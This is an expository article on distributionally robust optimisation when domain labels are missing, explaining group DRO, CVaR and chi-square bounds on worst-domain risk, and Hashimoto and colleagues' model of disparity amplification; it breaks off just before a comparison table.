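# Distributionally robust optimisation without domain labels, and why the worst-domain risk cannot then be computed

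## Domains, average risk and worst-domain risk

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for choosing a decision, such as the parameters of a machine-learning model, that does as well as possible under the worst of several candidate probability distributions. Machine-learning researchers apply it to models that are accurate on average but much less accurate on one part of the population. Speech recognisers, for example, have high overall accuracy but make far more errors on speakers with minority accents. If the developer has recorded which part each example comes from, the error on each part is an average over its examples, and training can aim to reduce the largest error. Often no such record exists. The data then do not determine the error on the worst part, so the developer can only bound it, or estimate it by making assumptions about the parts.

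Some definitions first. An example $z=(x,y)$ consists of an input $x$ and the correct answer $y$. A loss function $\ell(\theta;z)$ scores how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on it. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; training normally uses a smoother penalty. The risk of a model on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

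Developers have only a sample from $P$, so the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over that sample.

A domain is a part of the population on which someone wants to judge performance separately, for example the speakers of one dialect or the patients of one hospital. Papers also say group, subpopulation, subclass or environment. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write the population as a mixture of $K$ domains,

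$$P=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k P_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of examples within domain $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is that domain's share of the population. Each domain has its own risk $R_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_k}[\ell(\theta;z)]$, and the worst-domain risk is the largest of them:

$$R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_{k} R_k(\theta).$$

The average risk is $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$, which weights each domain by its share of the population. Suppose one domain makes up 95% of the population and another 5%. Model A errs on 4% of the large domain and 40% of the small one, so its average error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%. Model B errs on 6% and 10%, which gives 6.2%. ERM selects A, although its worst-domain error is four times that of B, because one percentage point on the large domain changes the average as much as nineteen points on the small one. Hashimoto and colleagues call it representation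 disparity when $R$ is low but $R_{\max}$ is high because of a domain with small $\alpha_k$.

Such gaps occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with realistic shifts between training and use. In one example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reaches 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas but 32.8% on images from Africa, a region with far fewer images in the data.

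### Which domains, and who has the labels

A low $R_{\max}$ also protects against changes in how often each domain occurs. If the same domains occur in new proportions $q_k$, the risk becomes $\sum_k q_k R_k$, which cannot exceed $R_{\max}$ because it is a weighted average of the $R_k$. Koh and colleagues call this setting subpopulation shift and distinguish it from domain generalisation, in which the test population contains domains absent from training. Their example of domain generalisation is a tumour detector that is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and then used at another. A low $R_{\max}$ does not guarantee a low risk there, because the new hospital's risk is not among the $R_k$. Real problems can combine the two settings, as the satellite task does. Its training images predate 2013 and its test images date from 2016 or later, but the regions stay the same.

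Domains may be disjoint or may overlap. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *DORO* with two features, race (White or Others) and sex. Crossing them gives four disjoint domains, such as White Male and Others Female. Taking each feature value by itself also gives four domains, White, Others, Male and Female, but these overlap, since a white man belongs to both White and Male. The mixture formula above then no longer holds, because the shares add up to more than one. $R_{\max}$ is still well defined, because each $P_k$ is $P$ restricted to domain $k$, but its value depends on the choice of domains. The risk on Male, for example, is a weighted average of the risks on White Male and Others Male, so the highest risk among the four overlapping domains is never higher than the highest among the four crossed ones, and may be much lower.

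An example's domain label identifies the domain it belongs to, and is distinct from the class label that the model has to predict. Zhai and colleagues call training domain-aware when the algorithm has these domain labels and domain-oblivious when it does not; in the oblivious setting even the number of domains $K$ is unknown. The labels can be missing for several reasons. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that developers of speech recognisers and translation systems often do not ask users for sensitive demographic information. Labels can also be missing because nobody could tell beforehand which division of the population would matter. This second problem is harder to fix, because a developer can in principle go back and collect a known attribute but would not know to collect an unsuspected one. Zhai and colleagues add that the domain can also be hard to extract from the input.

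In a third setting, between these two, domain labels are available only in the validation data (the held-out examples used to choose among trained models). The benchmark study *Change is Hard* (2023) compares methods when attributes are known in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. Zhai and colleagues train without domain labels and then pick the best model with a labelled validation set, which they call an oracle strategy. In the benchmark, when the training attributes are unknown, methods designed to work on domains use the classes instead, since these are the only division left in the data.

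### Distributionally robust optimisation and its labelled form

DRO is older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must fix the stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed only the mean and the variance of the demand, and looked for the best decision under the worst distribution that fits both. The general problem is

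$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$, called the ambiguity set or uncertainty set, contains the distributions against which the decision should hold up. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the observed sample's distribution, the problem reduces to ERM. If it contains every distribution over the possible examples, the worst case puts all its weight on the single hardest example, and the solution becomes very cautious. Early work, such as Scarf's, fixed a few moments of the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such sets always include implausible members. Later work instead took all distributions within some radius of the observed data, and the radius sets the degree of caution.

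When domain labels are available there is a more targeted choice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study group DRO, whose ambiguity set consists of the labelled domains and all their mixtures. The worry behind this choice is that a general ball around the training distribution makes the model prepare for shifts that will never happen. With $m$ labelled domains and weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and sum to one, the objective is

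$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta).$$

For a fixed model, the sum is linear in $q$, so it is largest when all the weight is on the domain with the highest risk. The inner maximum therefore equals $R_{\max}(\theta)$. In practice, training replaces each $R_g$ with the average loss on the training examples labelled $g$.

The algorithm alternates between the weights and the model. At each step it takes an example from some domain $g$, computes the loss, and multiplies that domain's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size $\eta$:

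$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta\,\ell(\theta;z)}.$$

It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by $q_g$. For example, suppose two domains have weights of 0.5 each and average losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and both are updated at once with $\eta=0.5$. The factors are about 1.65 and 1.11, so the weights after rescaling are 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would bring the first weight to 0.98. In a real run the losses change. The gradient steps now concentrate on the first domain, so its loss should fall until another domain has the higher loss and begins to gain weight.

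An earlier version of the algorithm picked the domain with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that the error of their gradual update shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, with a constant that grows with the number of domains. The proof requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

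Labelled group DRO remains in use. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) builds a privacy-preserving training method on the same exponential update, with noise added to the domain losses. All these versions need labels to determine which domain's weight to raise. Without labels, a developer has to change the ambiguity set (for instance, to a chi-square ball around the training distribution) or guess the domains.

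### The recurring datasets

Waterbirds is one of three datasets that recur in this literature. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. This makes the background a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the class in most of the data but not in every domain. The four domains are the combinations of bird type and background, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

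CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, with 162,770 for training. The usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the training images, less than 1%, show blond men.

CivilComments, in the version of Koh and colleagues, consists of comments on online articles, and the model classifies each comment as toxic or not. Each of the sixteen domains combines one of the two classes with the mention of one of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). The domains overlap, and most comments belong to none of them. A classifier may learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

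In all three, each domain combines a class with an attribute, which is the background, the gender or the identity. A developer in the oblivious setting has the class label of every training example but not the attribute.

The comparison by Sagawa and colleagues on the two image datasets gives the usual reference values for how much domain labels help. Upweighting, a simpler way to use the labels, samples every domain equally often during training. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-domain accuracy, in per cent.

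| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |

Group DRO lowers average accuracy by two to four points and raises worst-domain accuracy by about 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Upweighting comes close on both, but on a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 64.8% on the worst domain, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Upweighting samples all domains equally even though some are harder to fit than others, a difference that group DRO's exponential update responds to.

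These gains depend on keeping the model from fitting its training set perfectly. A large neural network can reach a perfect fit, and its training loss is then close to zero on every domain, including rare ones. Such a model is optimal for both ERM and group DRO, so changing the objective makes little difference. When trained to that point on CelebA, both methods had 41.1% accuracy on the worst domain of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which prevents the perfect fit. Worst-domain accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ERM.

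The labels need not be exactly right. A further experiment on CelebA replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 domains. The model still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four domains. This is encouraging for methods that guess domains, although somebody had to know that lipstick was a sensible substitute for gender.

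Comparing figures from different papers requires care, especially on CelebA, because papers divide it into domains differently. Sagawa and colleagues use the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Zhai and colleagues cross hair colour with eight features (male, female, young, old, attractive, not attractive, straight hair and wavy hair), giving sixteen overlapping domains. These include the original four, so a given model's worst-domain accuracy over the sixteen cannot be higher than over the four. Yet Zhai and colleagues report 53.9% for ERM, above the 47.8% in the table, so the choice of domains cannot explain the difference. The two papers also use different networks (ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50) and different training settings. Either could explain the difference, as could chance, and a comparison across the two papers would mix these effects with that of the training method.

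## Why data without domain labels do not fix the worst-domain risk

Suppose a model classifies ten people and misclassifies two of them. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its average risk is 0.2. Now divide the ten people into two domains. If each domain has five people and one error, both have a risk of 0.2, so $R_{\max}=0.2$. If each domain has five people but one contains both errors, that domain has a risk of 2/5, so $R_{\max}=0.4$. If the two misclassified people form a domain of their own, $R_{\max}=1.0$. The inputs, correct answers and model outputs are the same in all three cases. Only the division into domains differs, and data without domain labels do not record it.

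A larger sample would not help, because ten million people with two million errors could be divided in the same three ways. More computing time would not help either, since every loss is already known exactly. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observable data determines its value. The average risk is identified here, but $R_{\max}$ is not. Hashimoto and colleagues likewise say that, without membership labels for their unknown user groups, there is "no way to directly measure the worst-case risk".

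If domains can be of any size, the data barely constrain the worst-domain risk. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that any imperfect classifier has a worst-domain accuracy of zero under some assignment of domain labels, such as one that makes every example its own domain. A lower limit on domain size excludes such assignments, and we can then calculate the exact range of worst-domain risks that the data allow.

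### The interval of possible values

Write $L=\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss of a fixed model on a random example, and suppose that every domain makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. The upper limit on $R_{\max}$ is then the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, a risk measure from portfolio optimisation. It is the mean loss over the worst $\alpha$ share of the population. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it by its dual formula, a minimisation over a single number $\eta$:

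$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\right\},\qquad (t)_+=\max(t,0).$$

If ten people have losses of 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, and $\alpha=0.2$, then setting $\eta=2$ gives 2 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.5, the mean of the two largest losses. Setting $\eta=0$ gives 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is too high. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) states that the minimum always lies at the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the loss, the cut-off between the worst $\alpha$ share and the rest.

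For disjoint domains that cover the population, each with a share of at least $\alpha\le 1/2$, the general statement is

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\;\le\;R_{\max}(\theta)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta),$$

and $R_{\max}$ can take every value in this interval, including both ends.

The average risk is a lower bound on the worst-domain risk because it is a weighted average of the domain risks. The two are equal if a fair coin assigns each person to one of two domains. Each domain then contains half the population and has the same distribution as the whole, so both domain risks equal the average.

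For the upper bound, take any domain $k$ with share $\alpha_k$ and any number $\eta$. Since $L\le\eta+(L-\eta)_+$,

$$R_k\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\mid k\big]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(L-\eta)_+\big].$$

The second step uses the fact that $(L-\eta)_+$ is never negative, so the people in domain $k$ contribute at most the whole of its population mean. The inequality holds for every $\eta$, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, so $R_k\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. To reach this end, make the worst $\alpha$ share of the population one domain and everybody else the other. The second domain has a share of $1-\alpha$, which is large enough because $\alpha\le 1/2$. (If $\alpha$ were above one half, there would be room for only one domain, and $R_{\max}$ would simply be the average risk.)

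Mixing the two constructions gives the values in between. The first domain still has share $\alpha$, but only a fraction $t$ of it comes from the worst share, and the remainder is a random draw from the population. Its risk is $t\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+(1-t)\,\mathbb{E}[L]$, and the rest of the population has a risk no higher than the average. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $R_{\max}$ therefore takes every value from $\mathbb{E}[L]$ to $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$.

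In the example of ten people with two errors, $\alpha=0.5$ gives an interval from 0.2 to 0.4, and $\alpha=0.2$ gives one from 0.2 to 1.0. In a small sample, the upper end may be unattainable. With $\alpha=0.25$ the formula gives a CVaR of 0.8, which is two errors among two and a half people, but a real domain needs at least three people, so its risk cannot exceed 2/3. The upper end is exactly attainable when $\alpha$ times the sample size is a whole number, and always in a continuous population. When many examples have the same loss at the cut-off, as they do with the zero-one loss, the worst share includes some of them and leaves out others.

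Econometricians had such bounds well before this literature. In 1995 Horowitz and Manski asked which values of a population's mean remain possible when records from elsewhere contaminate the data and nobody knows which records those are. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts this approach with robust statistics, which develops estimators that such errors barely affect. A domain with unknown members fits Horowitz and Manski's setting if everyone outside it counts as contamination. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) summarises their answer: the bounds are the means of two truncated distributions, one that keeps only the lowest outcomes and one that keeps only the highest. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds would be valid. The version of the result used in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) requires only a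 limit on the contaminated share, not the exact share. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) extends the truncated-mean formula from continuous outcomes to discrete ones, which include the zero-one loss.

The Horowitz–Manski bounds apply to one particular domain, such as the speakers of one dialect. If that domain contains half of the ten people, its risk can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. When all ten people are divided into domains, the worst-domain risk is at least 0.2, because every error must fall in some domain.

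This last argument fails if the domains leave people out or overlap. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues allow an example to belong to no domain, one domain or several. If the domains contain only the eight people whom the model judged correctly, $R_{\max}$ is 0, below the average of 0.2. Overlap can also bring $R_{\max}$ below the average, even when the domains cover everybody. Suppose one domain contains person 1 and the eight correctly judged people, and another contains person 2 and the same eight. Each domain then has one error among nine people, so $R_{\max}$ is about 0.11. It is below the average because the eight correctly judged people count in both domains, while each error counts in only one. The upper bound still holds in both cases, because its proof considers one domain at a time. If the domains don't cover everybody, the lower bound drops to the mean loss over the $\alpha$ share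 of the population with the lowest losses. On a benchmark whose domains overlap and leave examples out, such as CivilComments, a worst-domain error below the average error would not by itself indicate a mistake in the calculation.

### The choice between models

The data also do not generally determine which of two models has the lower $R_{\max}$. Let model A err on persons 1 and 2 and model B on persons 3, 4 and 5, so their average risks are 0.2 and 0.3. The table gives $R_{\max}$ for each model under two possible divisions.

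| Minority domain | Majority domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | The other eight | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Persons 3, 4 and 5 | The other seven | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Model B is better under the first division, and model A is better under the second. The data without domain labels are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those data must choose the same model both times and will be wrong in one case.

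In some special cases, the comparison has the same result for every division into domains. If B errs on everyone A errs on, and on others too, A is at least as good in every domain. A also has the lower worst-domain risk whenever the upper bound on that risk for A is below B's average risk. With the zero-one loss and an error rate for A below $\alpha$, this means A's error rate must be less than $\alpha$ times B's. If the smallest domain may make up 5% of the population, A must make fewer than one twentieth as many errors as B. Competing models for the same task rarely differ that much.

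When only some domains are labelled, lowering the risk on those domains does not directly control the risk on the others. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proposition that group DRO with an incomplete list of domains either does not improve on ERM on some omitted domain, or has a solution with a higher risk than ERM on such a domain.

### Why the upper bound ranks classifiers by average error

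Since $R_{\max}$ cannot be computed, a natural substitute is to choose the model with the lowest upper bound on it. For classification accuracy, this is nearly the same as choosing the model with the lowest average error.

The case of CVaR takes two lines. Let $e$ be the model's error rate. If $e$ is at least $\alpha$, the worst $\alpha$ share of the population consists entirely of errors and its mean loss is 1. If $e$ is smaller, the worst share contains all the errors plus some correct answers, and its mean loss is $e/\alpha$. Hence

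$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

This never decreases when $e$ rises, so a model with fewer errors never has the higher CVaR. The two models described earlier had average errors of 5.8% and 6.2%, and errors of 40% and 10% on the smaller domain. With $\alpha=0.05$, the true share of the smaller domain, CVaR is 1 for both. With $\alpha=0.1$, it is 0.58 for the first model and 0.62 for the second, so the first has the lower CVaR even though its worst-domain error is four times as high.

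Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a more general theorem. It concerns ambiguity sets based on an $f$-divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ lies from $P$ by averaging a function of the density ratio $r=q/p$:

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)],\qquad f\ \text{convex},\quad f(1)=0.$$

The ratio $r(z)$ is the weight of example $z$ under $Q$ relative to its weight under $P$. Choosing $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Let $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$ be the highest risk over all distributions $Q$ with $D_f(Q\|P)\le\delta$ that give no probability to examples impossible under $P$. The theorem assumes the zero-one loss and $\delta>0$. For any two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

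- if $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)<1$, then $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)<R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)$ exactly when $R(\theta_1)<R(\theta_2)$;
- if $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)=1$ and $R(\theta_1)\le R(\theta_2)$, then $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)=1$.

The same relations hold between the averages over a training sample, so DRO and ERM have the same best models as long as some model has a worst-case risk below 1.

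The proof rests on the fact that the zero-one loss takes only two values. Because $f$ is convex, the worst-case distribution can give one common weight $r_1$ to all the errors and another, $r_0$, to all the correct answers. The worst-case risk is then $e\,r_1$, and it depends on the model only through the error rate. Hu and colleagues show that it rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. For the chi-square ball the calculation gives

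$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}=e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}\qquad\text{for } e\le\frac{1}{1+\delta},$$

and 1 for higher error rates. With $\delta=1$, an error rate of 0.2 gives 0.60 and one of 0.3 gives 0.76. Which people the model misjudges does not enter the formula. A practical consequence that Hu and colleagues draw is that tuning a training setting by the worst-case zero-one risk amounts to tuning it by ordinary accuracy.

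The result requires that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the CVaR version and shows that randomised models can escape it. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and at least four of the five are right on every example, then picking one at random for each prediction still gives an average accuracy of 90%. But no example has an expected loss above 0.2, so CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single classifier with the same accuracy. Randomising spreads the errors more evenly over people, which lowers the upper bound for every possible domain, but a person's result may then depend on which classifier is picked.

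### Training on a smooth loss

Training usually replaces the zero-one loss, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth loss such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Such a loss takes many values, so the average no longer determines the tail. Suppose model C has a loss of 0.1 on nine people and 3.0 on the tenth, and model D has 0.4 on nine people and 1.0 on the tenth. The averages are 0.39 and 0.46, so ERM selects C. CVaR at level 0.1 is 3.0 for C and 1.0 for D, so worst-tail training selects D. In a two-class problem, both models still misclassify the tenth person, because even D's loss of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of only 37% for the correct class.

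Minimising CVaR on a smooth loss can therefore produce a different classifier from ERM, one that errs on different people. The difference arises because examples with a loss below $\eta$ drop out of the gradient of the dual formula, so only the hard ones affect the model. This may lower $R_{\max}$ if the hard examples mostly belong to the worst domain. The theorem allows this, since it shows only that no classifier has a lower zero-one CVaR than the one with the fewest errors.

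Hu and colleagues are also pessimistic about smooth losses. They prove that, for a model with a single real-valued output, any stationary point of the DRO objective (a point where its gradient vanishes) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss function, which penalises large losses more heavily. They argue that in classification the steeper loss mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Their experiments used linear models on eight datasets and a ball of radius 0.5 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which $f(r)=r\log r$. The DRO models differed from ERM's, but their average error was higher on all eight datasets, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points on census income data to 5.6 points on satellite images. Under the worst reweighting of the classes, DRO had a higher error than ERM on five datasets, a lower error on two and the same error on one.

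Regression is a more favourable case because the same loss can be used for training and evaluation. Duchi and Namkoong analyse a population that mixes several normal distributions with different means and the same variance. The task is to choose one number or vector as the estimate for everybody under squared loss. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the estimate that minimises CVaR approaches the one that minimises the worst-domain risk, without using domain labels. With two domains centred at 0 and 10 and shares of 90% and 10%, minimising the average loss gives an estimate of 1, while the CVaR estimate tends to 5. This result depends on the distributions being normal, because with other kinds of noise the largest losses need not come from the domain with the highest mean loss.

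### Information that narrows the interval

Raising the lower limit on the domain shares reduces the upper bound. Li and colleagues suggest basing the limit on a known group of about the right size. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they want good predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or older. The smallest such racial group makes up 5% of the data, so they set $\alpha=0.05$. When no such group is apparent, they instead fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which CVaR does not exceed it. With the zero-one loss, if a model has a 5% error rate and the highest acceptable loss is 20%, this $\alpha$ is 0.25. Every domain that makes up at least a quarter of the population then has an error rate of at most 20%, whoever belongs to it.

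The interval also shrinks if we can specify which attributes may define a domain. Let $Z$ be a set of recorded attributes, such as age and race, and suppose that the loss is independent of domain membership given $Z$. Each person's loss can then be replaced by the expected loss for people with the same attributes, $\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}[L\mid Z]$, and the upper bound becomes the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$. This averaging removes variation among people with the same attributes, which cannot affect the risk of any allowed domain. If the ten people fall into two age bands of five, each with one error, $\mu(Z)$ is 0.2 for everyone and the interval shrinks to that single value. Li and colleagues describe a range of choices for $Z$, from $(X,Y)$, which lets domains depend on the whole input and the correct answer, to a single variable. If a domain depends on something outside $Z$, its risk can exceed the bound.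 The warfarin data illustrate this danger, since prediction errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

A second dataset may record domains but not losses. For example, a developer might know the model's error rate in each region and have census figures on how many people there speak a given dialect. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes how Cross and Manski apply the Horowitz–Manski bounds to such combinations. If the error rate in a region is 10% and speakers of the dialect make up 90% of its people, their error rate there is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If they make up 10%, it can be anything from 0 to 100%. Regions with nearly uniform populations are therefore the most informative. Assuming that errors are unrelated to dialect within each region would give a single value, but this assumption is strong and cannot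 be tested with the two datasets.

Other assumptions concern how domains differ. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their upper bound, based on a chi-square ball, is tighter when losses vary much more between domains than within them. If every member of the worst domain has a high loss and nobody else does, the worst tail is that domain. Hu and colleagues instead let users group the training data by class, subcategory or time and place of collection, and allow only the proportions of these groups to change. Examples in the same group must then share a weight, so the theorem no longer applies. On a letter-recognition dataset with the classes as groups, this lowered the error under the worst reweighting from 36.6% with ERM to 22.5%, but raised average error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

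Stronger assumptions about structure can replace domain labels, although two data-generating processes can produce the same unlabelled data but differ in which feature is spurious. Jain and colleagues assume that a model's predictions on a coherent domain depend on different training examples from its predictions elsewhere. They estimate how much each training example influences each prediction on the validation data, and find the direction in which these patterns of influence vary most. Within each class, they use this direction to split the validation examples into two guessed domains, choosing the cut-off so that the domain with lower accuracy contains 35% of the examples. They then remove the training examples that most harm the worse guessed domains and retrain. Worst-domain accuracy rose from 57.9% with ERM to 81.0% on Waterbirds, and from 45.9% to 83.8% on the CelebA hair-colour task.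 Calculating these accuracies required the benchmarks' true domain labels, which a developer in the oblivious setting would not have.

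## Text autocomplete for two dialect groups: a bound over all large enough domains

Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that each domain makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. They minimise an upper bound on $R_{\max}$ in training that follows from this assumption, and they tried the method on text autocomplete for two dialects of American English. They were also concerned that disparities may grow over time, which they call disparity amplification. For example, people whose accent a speech recogniser often gets wrong may stop using it and so stop supplying data, and the next version may then serve their accent even worse.

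### How retraining can shrink a domain

Their model of the process runs in rounds. In round $t$, domain $k$ has an expected number of users $\lambda_k^{(t)}$, and the developer trains a model $\theta^{(t)}$ on everyone's data. Users then stay or leave. A retention function $\nu$, which decreases as risk rises, gives the fraction who stay, and $b_k$ new users join each round:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j \lambda_j^{(t+1)}}.$$

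For example, with $\nu(x)=1-x$ and the zero-one loss, a domain with a 30% error rate loses 30% of its users per round. The developer knows neither $\nu$ nor the $b_k$ and sees only the pooled data.

In a small example, a model that starts out fair does not stay fair. Users belong to one of two groups, whose correct answers are $-1$ and $1$. The model returns a single number $\theta$ for all users, the loss is $(\theta-Z)^2$, and the same number of new users join each group. When the groups are equal in size, ERM returns the mean, 0, and both groups have a risk of 1. If the fraction of a group that stays at risk $x$ is $\nu(x)=e^{-x}$, then 37% of each group stay and the groups remain equal in size. But if the group whose correct answer is 1 reaches a 60% share by chance, the mean becomes 0.2, that group's risk falls to 0.64, and the other group's risk rises to 1.44. Then 53% of the larger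 group stay, but only 24% of the smaller.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition for this instability. Take $K$ domains with equal numbers of users and equal risks $R$, and a strongly convex loss. A small deviation from balance grows whenever

$$\rho_{\max}\big(G H^{-1}G^{\top}\big)\;>\;\frac{K\,\big(1-\nu(R)\big)}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

Here $G$ stacks the gradients of the domain risks, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average risk, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how much a change in the shares alters the domain risks once the developer retrains. The right side is large when retention hardly depends on risk, or when so many users leave regardless of risk that new users soon restore the balance. In the example, the gradients are 2 and $-2$ and $H=2$, so the left side is $(4+4)/2=4$. The right side is $2(e-1)$, about 3.4, so the fair solution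 is unstable.

The same equations imply that, near balance, any excess of one group over its balanced size grows by a factor of $3/e$, about 1.10, per round. In the long run $\theta$ approaches the mean of one group. The other group still gains as many new users as before, but its share tends to zero because nearly everyone in the favoured group now stays and that group keeps growing.

The problem is worse with the absolute loss $|\theta-Z|$. ERM then returns the median, which equals the larger group's value whenever the groups differ in size, and no retention function makes the balance between the groups stable.

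### A ball that contains every large enough domain

To limit the risk of unknown domains, Hashimoto and colleagues use DRO with a chi-square ball. With $r=dQ/dP$ again as the relative weight of an example, the chi-square divergence is

$$D(Q\|P)=\int\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2dP=\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]-1,$$

where the second form uses the fact that $r$ has a mean of one under $P$.

Now let $Q$ be the distribution $P_k$ of a domain with share $\alpha_k\ge\alpha$. Since $P$ contains $P_k$ with weight $\alpha_k$, no example can have an $r$ above $1/\alpha_k$. Therefore

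$$D(P_k\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]-1\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\,\mathbb{E}_P[r]-1\;=\;\frac{1}{\alpha_k}-1\;\le\;\frac1\alpha-1.$$

Every large enough domain thus lies in the ball of radius $\delta=1/\alpha-1$ around $P$. The highest risk over this ball, $R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta)$, is at least as high as the risk of each of these domains, so it is at least $R_{\max}(\theta)$. A smaller ball would not contain every such domain in general, because a domain of share $\alpha$ that doesn't overlap with the rest of the population has a divergence of exactly $1/\alpha-1$ from $P$.

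The paper uses the radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. Its proof replaces $(r-1)^2$ with its largest possible value at every example, whereas the calculation above also uses the mean of $r$. Both radii are 1 at $\alpha=0.5$, but at $\alpha=0.1$ the paper's radius is 81 and the one calculated above is 9.

Even the smaller ball gives a looser bound than CVaR, the exact upper limit on $R_{\max}$ when nothing but $\alpha$ is known. CVaR is the worst case over distributions whose $r$ never exceeds $1/\alpha$, and all of these lie in the ball, so

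$$R_{\max}\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{dro}}.$$

In the earlier example of ten people and two errors, CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is 0.4. With a radius of 1, the formula for the zero-one loss, $e+\sqrt{\delta e(1-e)}$, gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The worst distribution in the ball gives each misclassified person a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 0.5. A domain that contains half of the people cannot give anyone a weight above 2, so no such domain has a risk of 0.6.

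The table compares the bounds for this case and for two more accurate classifiers.

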